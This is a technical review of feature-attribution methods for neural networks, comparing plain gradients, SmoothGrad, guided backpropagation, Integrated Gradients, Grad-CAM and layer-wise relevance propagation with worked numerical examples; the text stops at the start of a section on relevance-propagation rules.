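# Gradient-based and decomposition-based attribution methods for neural networks

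## What an attribution map measures and how the methods are sorted

Attribution methods explain one output of a trained neural network by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its role in that output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap. Researchers developed most of the standard methods for image classifiers between about 2013 and 2017, and have since adapted them to transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. A common use is to check whether a model reaches its answers for acceptable reasons. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heatmap concentrated on the snow would reveal this shortcut even if the classifier's accuracy were high.

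The check depends on reading the map correctly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that a strange map may result from a problem with the model or with the attribution method, and that it is hard to tell which. Reading a map therefore requires knowing what its scores measure, because heatmaps that look alike can measure quite different things.

### The network, the target score and the baseline

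The input is a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xd), called features. For a colour image, these are the red, green and blue values of every pixel. A classifier turns x into one score per class, and a last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. An attribution map explains a single number, the target score, which is usually the score of one class before the softmax (the logit). The network can then be treated as a function f whose value f(x) is the target score. In a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, "monkey" and "spoon" have different target scores, and one would expect their maps to differ.

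An attribution map is a list of d scores R1, …, Rd, one for each feature. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the usual colours, with red for features that raise the target score and blue for those that lower it.

The gradient of f at x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xi. Each is the rate at which the target score changes when xi alone changes slightly. Backpropagation, the chain-rule computation also used in training, computes all d of them in one backward pass through the layers.

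A baseline x′ is a reference input that stands for "feature absent". Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by analogy with blame, which people assign by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition they use a black image. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, tested the attribution method DeepLIFT on DNA sequences, where they used the background frequencies of the four letters or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence. The choice of baseline affects which features can be highlighted, because a feature that equals its baseline value contributes nothing. If black is zero, multiplying gradients by pixel values can never highlight a black ball on a white background, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad*.

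### Sensitivity and decomposition

Ancona and colleagues separate two questions with an example that needs no neural network. Two investments x1 and x2 produce a total capital after ten years of

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2,

and someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The partial derivatives are 1.05 and 10. An extra dollar does far more in the second investment, so x2 ranks first. The final capital, however, is $115,000, of which 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 came from x1 and 10 × 1,000 = $10,000 from x2. Now x1 ranks first, by more than ten to one. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000, which does not fit its own total.)

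Both rankings are correct. The partial derivatives measure sensitivity, which an investor needs to know when deciding where to put an extra dollar. The dollar amounts are a decomposition. They divide the total into shares and so account for the present balance. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", while decomposition addresses "what makes this image a car?" *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) equivalently describes a decomposition as explaining why the function reached its value instead of zero.

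A decomposition comes with an accounting condition, completeness:

R1 + … + Rd = f(x) − f(x′).

Sensitivities do not satisfy this condition. Montavon and colleagues note that squared partial derivatives sum to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep f is at x rather than how large f is there.

In the investment example, multiplying each derivative by the amount invested gives the exact decomposition relative to a baseline of zero dollars. This product, gradient × input, is itself an attribution method. Montavon and colleagues interpret it to mean that a feature counts if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it. On a linear model, it agrees with all the other methods that Ancona and colleagues compare, but on neural networks, which are nonlinear, the methods give different results. Completeness alone cannot determine which method is right because, as Wang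 and colleagues point out, it provides only one equation for d unknowns.

Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and decompositions "global" ones. In most of the literature, however, a local explanation concerns one prediction and a global explanation concerns the whole model, so sensitivities and decompositions are both local.

### A network whose output has levelled off

A network with two inputs and one hidden unit is enough to show the methods parting:

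f(x1, x2) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2).

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a very common nonlinearity in image classifiers. The unit is "off" when z is negative. For inputs of 0 or 1, the network computes "x1 or x2", so f(0, 0) = 0, while f(1, 0), f(0, 1) and f(1, 1) all equal 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use this network to illustrate saturation, in which an output has stopped responding to its inputs.

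The output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so completeness requires the scores to sum to 1. At (1, 1), the hidden unit receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so it is off and stays off under any tiny change to either input. Both partial derivatives are therefore zero, so the gradient × input scores are also zero and violate completeness.

The same problem can arise without derivatives. Occlusion replaces a feature with its baseline value, runs the network again and records the drop in the target score. For x1 the drop is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and for x2 it is f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 0. Yet replacing both inputs together lowers the output by 1. Either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so removing them one at a time shows no effect. Similarly, when Ancona and colleagues slid grey patches of different sizes over a photograph, the occlusion map changed with the patch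 size, and only the larger patches brought out the main subject.

Occlusion fails only when the example has both inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues use a version with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), at x = 2 with baseline 0. The gradient is again zero, but occlusion gives the correct drop of 1. They count this against gradients, arguing that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. They call this requirement Sensitivity(a), a confusing name because gradients, which fail it, are also called sensitivities.

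This problem occurs only in the flat region. At (0.3, 0.3), the two-input network outputs 0.6, the hidden unit is on, and both partial derivatives are 1. Gradient × input and occlusion both assign 0.3 to each feature, so the scores sum to the output of 0.6, as they should.

The zeros at (1, 1) are correct as sensitivities, because no small change to either input would alter the output. Shrikumar and colleagues describe them as a failure to model saturation, which is a fair criticism if the goal is a decomposition. A decomposition has to distribute a total of 1. One half each is the natural division, since the two inputs play the same role and have the same value, although 0.9 and 0.1 would also satisfy completeness. The total depends on the baseline, and is 0 when measured from (1, 0), where the output is already 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make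 a related point with the product x1·x2 at (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each factor one half from the baseline (0, 0), and gives everything to x2 from (1, 0), because only x2 changed.

### Four choices behind each method

Four choices are enough to distinguish the common methods. One is whether the attribution score estimates a sensitivity, a share of the target score, or a mixture of the two.

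Methods also differ in their backward rule. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by the derivative of each operation, which for a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Modified backward passes replace some of these derivatives with other rules. Guided backpropagation, for example, also discards any negative signal that reaches a ReLU on the way back. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) moves further from the derivative. It starts with the target score at the output, called relevance, and divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, according to how much each contributed. Ideally the total stays the same at every layer, a property called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to electric current, which divides at the junctions of a circuit without loss.

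Methods also differ in what they average. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradient maps. Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by x − x′. The two methods give different results on the small network at (1, 1). The gradient is zero everywhere near that point, so SmoothGrad with a little noise still gives zero. Integrated Gradients gives each input a nonzero share because the line from (0, 0) begins in the region where the gradient is 1.

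Finally, the methods differ in the layer at which they stop. Most continue down to the input features, but Grad-CAM stops at a late layer of a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. This layer has a coarse grid of positions, with many channels at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid to obtain one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps the positive part. The result shows where in the image the evidence for a class lies, but not in fine detail. For several networks benchmarked in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), the grid is 7 × 7 for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels.

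| Method | What the score estimates | Backward rule | What it averages | Layer of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity | Ordinary derivative | Nothing | Input |
| SmoothGrad | Sensitivity | Ordinary derivative | Maps from noisy copies of the input | Input |
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | Share of the target score | Redistribution of relevance | Nothing | Input |
| Integrated Gradients | Share of f(x) − f(x′) | Ordinary derivative | Gradients between baseline and input | Input |
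| Grad-CAM | Mixture: activation weighted by sensitivity | Ordinary derivative, down to the chosen layer | Gradients over the positions of each channel | Usually the last convolutional layer |

The choices can be combined fairly freely. Smilkov and colleagues also applied their noise averaging to Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and Wang and colleagues classify this averaging as post-processing that works with almost any gradient method. Sarpong and Commey use a different list: the definition of feature absence, the reference input, the path, the distribution of perturbations and the conservation rule. That list is better for occlusion and for methods that sample random masks, but it omits the layer, which makes it hard to say what distinguishes Grad-CAM.

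### Why published taxonomies disagree

Surveys generally sort methods into families, but the families differ between surveys, most clearly in where they place LRP. Ancona and colleagues treat ε-LRP, the variant with a small stabilising constant in its denominators, as a gradient-based method because they can rewrite its scores as the input multiplied by a modified gradient. A footnote restricts this to certain nonlinearities, which include ReLU but not the sigmoid. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) puts LRP in its own family, alongside gradient-based techniques, occlusion, and surrogates (simple models that imitate the network around one input). *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses only two categories, gradient-based and perturbation-based, and puts LRP in the first.

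Wang and colleagues distinguish decomposition methods from gradient methods and classify LRP as a decomposition method. They list gradient × input among the "vanilla" gradient methods, but note in the same passage that ε-LRP is equivalent to it up to a scaling factor. Their classification therefore puts two methods that produce proportional scores in different categories.

Papers also disagree about how to classify relevance propagation for transformers. AttnLRP is a form of relevance propagation with special rules for attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between words or image patches. In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues class it as an attention method, though they describe it as passing relevance backward through each operation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) classes LRP for transformers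 as a decomposition method. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes an attention-aware LRP as the input times a gradient with altered local rules, which would make it gradient-based by the criterion of Ancona and colleagues.

Surveys also classify other methods differently. Nishankar and colleagues class Integrated Gradients as a gradient method, whereas Sarpong and Commey place it in a separate family of path methods but keep LRP and DeepLIFT with the gradient methods. One survey treats Grad-CAM as a vanilla gradient method, and another puts it at the head of a separate family. Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, found the same inconsistency in other distinctions. Most of the ten taxonomies he examined separate local from global methods, and methods built into a model from those applied afterwards. Four of the six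 methods that more than one survey covered had received conflicting labels. His own scheme classifies methods only by whether they are local or global and whether they rely on a forward or a backward pass, and it places gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in the same category.

The families overlap because they are defined by different properties, and there is little disagreement about how the methods work. LRP is a decomposition method because of what its scores mean, and it is related to gradient methods because of how a program can compute those scores. AttnLRP is also an attention method because of the component it was designed for. One method can therefore fit all three descriptions, but a scheme that allows one label per method can reflect only one of these properties. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already noted that LRP does not obviously rely on gradients, yet reduces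 to gradient × input when every activation function is piecewise linear.

The labels mislead when someone reports a result for a whole family. Nishankar and colleagues' "gradient-based" family includes both the plain gradient, which gives every input of the small network a zero, and Integrated Gradients, which does not. Their attention family includes both AttnLRP, whose map depends on the class being explained, and Attention Rollout, which multiplies attention matrices without using the target score and so produces the same map for every class.

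## Gradient sensitivity maps and smoothing by added noise

The plain gradient map scores each feature by the partial derivative of the target score with respect to that feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman set out the usual version for image classifiers in 2013, and Wang and colleagues summarise the procedure. A program runs the image through the network, selects the logit of one class and backpropagates from it to the pixels. Each pixel has three derivatives, one for each colour, and the pixel's score is the largest absolute value. For example, derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 give a score of 0.7. The justification is that, to first order, the network behaves like a linear function w·x + b close to the given image, and the derivatives are its weights w.

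Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. Smilkov and colleagues explain that whether this matters depends on the data. Handwritten digits in MNIST are always white on black, so a positive derivative means that more ink would raise the class score. In photographs, a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, and the sign of the derivative on the ball changes accordingly. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also cap the scores at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the heatmap black.

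Another choice is whether to differentiate the logit or the probability. If fj is the logit of class j, the softmax gives class c the probability pc = exp(fc) / Σj exp(fj), and its derivative is

∂pc/∂xi = pc · (∂fc/∂xi − Σj pj · ∂fj/∂xi).

The bracket compares the feature's effect on the logit of class c with its average effect on all the logits. Suppose a network classifies cats into two breeds, and a patch of fur raises both logits at the same rate. The patch scores highly on the logit map and zero on the probability map, because the logit map shows what raises the score for one breed, while the probability map shows what favours that breed over the other.

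Probability gradients also shrink as the network becomes confident. With two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the difference between the two logit gradients. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. It scales the whole heatmap equally, so it does not change the pattern, but a weaker signal is easier to obscure.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

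Plain gradient maps of photographs look speckled. Two methods from 2014 produce much cleaner maps by changing how the backward pass handles each ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus designed Deconvolution to show which pattern in an image activates a chosen unit, and Springenberg and colleagues combined its ReLU rule with the ordinary derivative to make guided backpropagation.

Let y be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches it on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes R on if y is positive. Deconvolution ignores y and passes R on if R itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both to be positive. Four ReLUs are enough to show the differences:

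| y (forward) | R (backward) | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues point out that neither modified rule can identify features that lower the output. Both rules can also miss features that raise it, as in the small network from the previous section, f(x1, x2) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). At the input (0.3, 0.3), both partial derivatives are 1. The output subtracts the hidden unit, so the backward signal that reaches the unit is −1. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies this signal by each input's weight of −1 and obtains 1. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard the −1 and assign zero to both inputs, although raising either input raises the output.

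A more serious problem is that the maps hardly change when they are computed for a different class. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) traces this to the rule for negative signals. The analysis begins with an untrained network that has one layer of small filters with random weights, a ReLU, and a last layer of random weights that produces the class logits.

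A filter gets through the ReLU at a given image patch only if its dot product with the patch is positive, which means that it points roughly the same way as the patch. Averaging many such filters cancels their components in other directions and leaves a vector proportional to the patch. The backward pass adds up these filters, each multiplied by its weight in the last layer. Positive and negative weights are equally common, so in the plain gradient the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so the sum reproduces the patch, and the patches together reproduce the image. The choice of class affects only which filters have positive weights, and with enough filters this makes almost no difference to the average.

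Deconvolution ignores the forward ReLU, so in this network it also produces noise. It starts to reproduce the image once the network includes max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window. That response is nearly always positive, so pooling restores the forward ReLU's condition. Small filters also matter. When Nie and colleagues replaced the filters with a layer connected to every pixel, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 filters.

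Unlike random filters, many trained filters respond only to particular patterns such as edges. Guided backpropagation then recovers only the parts of the image that the convolutional layers let through, which is why its maps have clean outlines. Nie and colleagues tested how much the maps depend on the class using VGG-16, a trained image classifier. They computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the two maps was far larger for the plain gradient than for either modified method. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The plain gradient map changed markedly, while the maps from the other two methods stayed almost the same.

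They conclude that the two methods are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This is slightly too strong for trained networks, since the surviving patches depend on what the filters have learned to detect. But if a map is nearly the same for "panda" and "busby", a user cannot use it to learn why the network chose one of them.

### Saturation and fluctuation

The plain gradient does depend on the class, but one of its weaknesses is saturation, which leaves the small network's map blank wherever x1 + x2 is above 1. To address this, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, suggest comparing the input with a baseline, as Integrated Gradients does.

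The gradient of the same network can change abruptly. Both derivatives drop from 1 at (0.49, 0.50) to 0 at (0.51, 0.50), while the output rises only from 0.99 to 1. A ReLU network computes a function made of many linear pieces, and the gradient jumps wherever two different pieces meet. A large image classifier has a vast number of these boundaries.

Smilkov and colleagues examined these jumps by adding a very small amount of random noise (standard deviation 0.01) to a photograph and tracking one pixel's derivatives along the line from the original to the noisy version. The two versions look identical to a person, and the network classified every image on the line correctly. But the pixel's derivatives varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative anywhere in the image.

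A function of one variable makes the effect easy to calculate:

h(x) = x + 0.01·sin(500x).

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.01, so a plot of h looks like a straight line with slope 1. Its derivative is 1 + 5·cos(500x), which ranges from −4 to 6 and swings between these extremes each time x moves by about 0.006. Differentiation multiplies each ripple's amplitude by its frequency, so a tiny but rapid ripple can dominate the gradient.

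### Logit gradients that training does not determine

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a different kind of problem. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, because the factor exp(g(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fc to ∇fc + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function.

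For example, let the logits be 2·x1 for "cat" and x2 for "dog", and let x3 be a corner pixel that neither logit uses. The gradient of the cat logit is (2, 0, 0). Adding 10·x3 to both logits changes this gradient to (2, 0, 10), so the heatmap makes the classifier appear to rely on the corner pixel, even though its predictions and confidence are unchanged.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) examines the same weakness. Altering the image classifier VGG-19 in this way strongly distorted Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits but did not change heatmaps computed after the softmax.

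The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g even in a network that nobody has tampered with. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why logit gradients look sensible at all. They hypothesize that a logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class, so that its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical. They trained networks on the CIFAR-100 image dataset to strengthen or weaken this property. Strengthening it made the gradient maps clearer and weakening it made them noisier, although both changes reduced accuracy somewhat. If the hypothesis is right, a clear logit map may reflect what cats look like more than how the network distinguishes them from dogs.

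They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. Switching to probabilities removes the dependence on g but does not make the gradient reliable in general. Their appendix adds a ripple ε·sin(mx) to the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while its derivatives can change by 10. They also note that the loss gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, so stray variation left over from training can dominate it.

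Using the gradient of the difference between two logits avoids some of these difficulties. In the example, the gradient of "cat" minus "dog" is (2, −1, 0) with or without the added function, and it does not shrink as the network becomes confident. The user must name the rival class, which is often a sensible requirement, and this gradient is as sensitive to ripples as any other.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad addresses the fluctuation by averaging the gradient over a neighbourhood of the image. The procedure has four steps:

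1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. Make n copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
3. Compute the gradient map of the same target score for each copy.
4. Average the n maps.

As a formula, with ε1, …, εn for the noise added to the copies,

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σk ∇f(x + εk).

Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a percentage of the range of pixel values. Judging by eye on the image classifier Inception v3, they found that 10–20% gave a good balance between cleaning up the map and keeping the structure of the image, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with noise of 5–20% and about 50 copies.

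At x = 0, the derivative of the ripple function h is 6. Averaging the derivative over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple's contribution by exp(−(500σ)²/2). With σ = 0.001, the average is still 5.4. With σ = 0.005 it falls to 1.2, and with σ = 0.01 it falls to 1.0, the slope a person would read off the plot.

Saturation is harder to remove by averaging. At (1, 1) on the small network, a noisy copy has a nonzero gradient only if the noise lowers x1 + x2 from 2 to below 1. The sum of the two noise terms has standard deviation σ√2, so the expected gradient for each input is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −1/(σ√2). This is about 0.08 for σ = 0.5 and about 0.24 for σ = 1. If the inputs range from 0 to 1, the recommended maximum of 20% gives σ = 0.2 and an expected gradient of about 0.0002. With 50 copies, the program will almost certainly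 return exactly zero.

The larger values come from points at least about 0.7 away from (1, 1), where the gradient is nonzero. At σ = 1, only about 12% of the copies have both inputs between 0 and 1, so the score of 0.24 mostly reflects inputs that the network would never receive. Smoothing can also lower the score. At (0.3, 0.3), where the gradient is 1, noise of σ = 1 lowers the average to 0.61. The smoothed score at each point is an average of the gradients at and around that point.

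Fifty copies may also be too few. At (1, 1) with σ = 0.5, each copy contributes either 1 or 0, so the average over 50 copies is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.04. Using 800 copies would reduce the standard error to about 0.01. *SAM* (2020) compared maps of real classifiers made from 50 copies with maps made from 100, 200, 500 and 800, at a fixed noise level. The maps were nearly identical for networks trained to resist adversarial changes, but consistently less similar for ordinary networks on all three measures. Anyone who reads individual pixel scores, and not just the overall picture, should check that adding more copies no longer changes the map much.

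Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input does not remove the effect of the arbitrary part of a logit. If that part adds 10 to the derivative in every copy, it also adds 10 to the average. Averaging can also fail to remove deliberate manipulation. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) merged language classifiers with a second model built to give misleading gradients, while keeping the predictions nearly the same. Both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad then gave very high scores to the first word of a sentence or to common function words. Integrated Gradients was the most resistant to the manipulation.

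### What the average estimates, and its variants

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) defines SmoothGrad as the expected gradient over a neighbourhood of x. This has a useful consequence. For Gaussian noise, the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad is the exact sensitivity of the network's output averaged over noisy inputs, rather than of the original output. Sarpong and Commey describe both SmoothGrad and its variant VarGrad this way, but the description fits only an average of signed derivatives. If the derivatives at two noisy copies of the input are 1 and −1, their average is 0, while the average of their absolute values is 1. Nielsen and colleagues define a saliency map with absolute values and SmoothGrad as an average of such maps, which taken literally means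 averaging absolute values. Implementations may have undocumented differences in which average they compute.

VarGrad replaces the average with the variance of the derivatives across the noisy copies, so it highlights features whose gradient is unstable. Squared SmoothGrad averages the squares of the derivatives, and equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. The examples so far show how much the choice of method matters. The first two rows use the investments from the previous section, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2.

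| Example | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Squared SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment x1, any noise | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Investment x2, any noise | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Small network at (1, 1), σ = 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Ripple function at 0, σ = 0.01 | 6 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 12.5 |

VarGrad assigns both investments a score of zero because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. An important feature can therefore be missing from a VarGrad map. Squaring keeps the order of the investments but raises the ratio between their scores from about 10 to about 90, which makes a heatmap look more concentrated.

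Earlier experiments had favoured squared gradients, and *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) offers a theoretical reason. The paper breaks the network's output into ripples of different frequencies, with higher frequencies for output that varies more rapidly as pixel values change. Taking a gradient amplifies the high frequencies, and averaging over noise suppresses them. Together they let through a band of frequencies, and more noise moves the band lower. This describes signed averaging well, and the ripple function in the SmoothGrad column behaves this way.

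Their formula applies the same filter to squared gradients, but it cannot hold for them in general, because squares are never negative and so the ups and downs of a ripple do not cancel. On the ripple function, squared SmoothGrad gives 13.5 at both σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, and the ripple accounts for 12.5 of it. Filtering out rapid fluctuations therefore does not explain why squared maps do well in experiments.

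NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image. It computes a gradient map for each of many slightly altered networks and averages the results. A variant, FusionGrad, adds noise to both the image and the weights. NoiseGrad avoids unnatural inputs and suits data such as text, where adding noise to the input makes less sense. However, the gradients it averages come from altered networks rather than the one in use.

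The two kinds of noise also give different average gradients. At (1, 1) on the small network, noise of 0.5 on the two input weights switches the hidden unit on as often as the same noise on the inputs, but mainly in the copies whose weights have shrunk. The average gradient is therefore about 0.03 with weight noise, compared with 0.08 with input noise.

The theoretical support for these averages is somewhat disputed. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, a 2024 paper on SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, treats it as unknown why they reduce noise, whether the average converges, and whether it represents the original gradient faithfully. For a ReLU network, SmoothGrad's average does converge as n grows, because the network has finitely many linear pieces and its gradients are therefore bounded. The limit is the gradient of the smoothed function, but it remains unclear how well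 that function represents the network.

### Is the noise real?

Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations for the speckle in plain gradient maps. It may be meaningless local variation that should be removed, or the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing hides which pixels matter. They leaned towards the first explanation but left the question open.

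Their measurements along the line between two near-identical images support some averaging, because a derivative that swings widely between images no one can tell apart is a poor guide to the effect of any visible change. But the noise in that experiment had a standard deviation of 0.01. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the recommended 10–20% is ten to twenty times as large and makes the copies visibly grainy. The experiment does not show that variation in the derivative over these larger distances is meaningless.

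There is also good evidence that the speckle comes from the network itself. The imperceptible change that switched the prediction from panda to busby came from the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction given by the loss gradient. If the gradient's fine detail were an artefact of the calculation, following it would not change the prediction so easily.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained convolutional networks that differed only in their activation functions, which ranged from a heavily rounded version of the ReLU to one almost as sharp as the ReLU itself. They measured speckle as the average spatial frequency of the gradient map, which is high when scores change sharply from pixel to pixel. Sharper activations gave more speckled maps on three image datasets, so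 the speckle depends on the function that the network computes. Their theorem linking speckle to the network's reliance on high-frequency information covers only the highest frequencies and assumes that neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, as they are in images.

The two explanations are compatible because they apply to changes of different sizes. For the ripple function at 0, the derivative of 6 correctly predicts the effect of a step of 0.0001. Over a step of 0.1, the output rises by 0.097, which the smoothed slope of 1 predicts better. Both slopes describe real behavior of the function. Someone studying adversarial examples needs the derivative, while someone asking which parts of a photograph matter usually wants something closer to the smoothed slope.

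Smoothing therefore loses useful information whenever the fine detail matters, and two recent papers try to measure this loss. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the "explanation gap" as the change in average spatial frequency between the plain map and the processed one. In their units, SmoothGrad lowered the frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 on a simple ReLU network, but only from 0.202 to 0.196 on its smoothed counterpart. On larger networks trained on ImageNet, the gap was 0.017 for the convolutional ResNet-50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer. By this measure, the usual amount of smoothing makes little difference to the transformer's maps. The measure is crude, since two maps can have the same average frequency and highlight entirely different objects.

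Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measure the distance between the smoothed and plain maps, which they call the fidelity error. In their experiments, this error grew steadily with the noise level, while maps from separately trained networks became more alike. They also prove an upper bound on the error proportional to σ√m, where σ is the noise level and m is the number of input values. The √m arises because the noise on every pixel adds to the distance between the noisy copy and the original, which is about 388σ for a 224 × 224 colour image. The bound must assume smooth activation functions, because near a point where a ReLU network's gradient jumps, even the slightest noise mixes two different gradients.

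Both measures take the plain gradient as the standard, so they count any smoothing as error. They show how far a smoothed map is from the plain gradient, but not whether it is a less accurate description of what the network uses. Retraining the network after removing the highlighted pixels is one way to test that separately.

Ye and Farnia reasonably conclude that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. A map should stay close to a network's own gradient if it is meant to explain why that network misclassified an image. When the goal is to learn about the data, such as which region of a retinal photograph indicates anaemia, the map should not depend on random variation in a single training run.

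### Choosing the noise level

The noise level can change the ranking of the features as well as the appearance of the map. If the ripple function is given a second input, so that the output is h(x1) + 3·x2, the plain gradient at 0 is 6 for x1 and 3 for x2. With noise of 0.01, the scores are 1 and 3, which reverses the order. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour show maps of the same photographs that differ visibly with the noise level, and warn that users are tempted to pick the setting that confirms what they expected.

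They propose a fixed rule that selects the noise level at which the band of frequencies let through best matches the network's own. To apply it, they compute squared SmoothGrad at many noise levels, multiply each result by σ to the power 5/2, and take the maximum. The rule relies on the questionable formula for squared gradients, so it is better regarded as a convention that prevents cherry-picking than as a way to find the correct level. Their alternative, SpectralLens, averages the squared maps over a range of noise levels. They also plot the level at which each pixel's score peaks, which at least shows how the scores depend on the noise level. They acknowledge that all of this multiplies the computation required.

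*AdaptGrad* (2024) deals with the noise that smoothing introduces. It sets each feature's noise level by the feature's distance from the nearer end of its permitted range, so that few noisy copies fall outside that range. However, a feature close to either end receives very little noise and may keep more of its original fluctuation. At (1, 1) on the small network, with inputs limited to the range 0 to 1, such a rule would add almost no noise, and the scores would stay at zero.

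Other methods avoid sampling. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces each unit's on-or-off derivative with a gradual one during the backward pass, which softens the map without repeated evaluations. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) trains the network to have smoother gradients, though the map then explains a different network from the original.

With ordinary SmoothGrad, the simplest safeguard is to compute and report maps at several noise levels, including zero. A region that stands out at every level is a safer basis for a conclusion than one that appears only at 15% noise.

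## Dividing the output layer by layer with relevance propagation

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input stabilizes a sensitivity map, but the scores still do not add up to the output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), whose scores do add up to it under at least some of its rules. LRP uses one forward pass to record every unit's activation and one backward pass to divide the target score. A unit's relevance is the sum of the portions it receives from the layer above, and the relevance of the pixels is the attribution map.

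The contribution of unit j to unit k in the next layer is zjk = aj·wjk, where aj is the activation of j and wjk is the weight of the connection. With a bias bk, the total input of k is zk = Σj zjk + bk. As a formula, conservation means that

f(x) = … = Σk Rk = Σj Rj = … = Σi Ri.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by this constraint and not by a particular algorithm, and they point out that many different divisions satisfy it.

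### Five rules on one neuron

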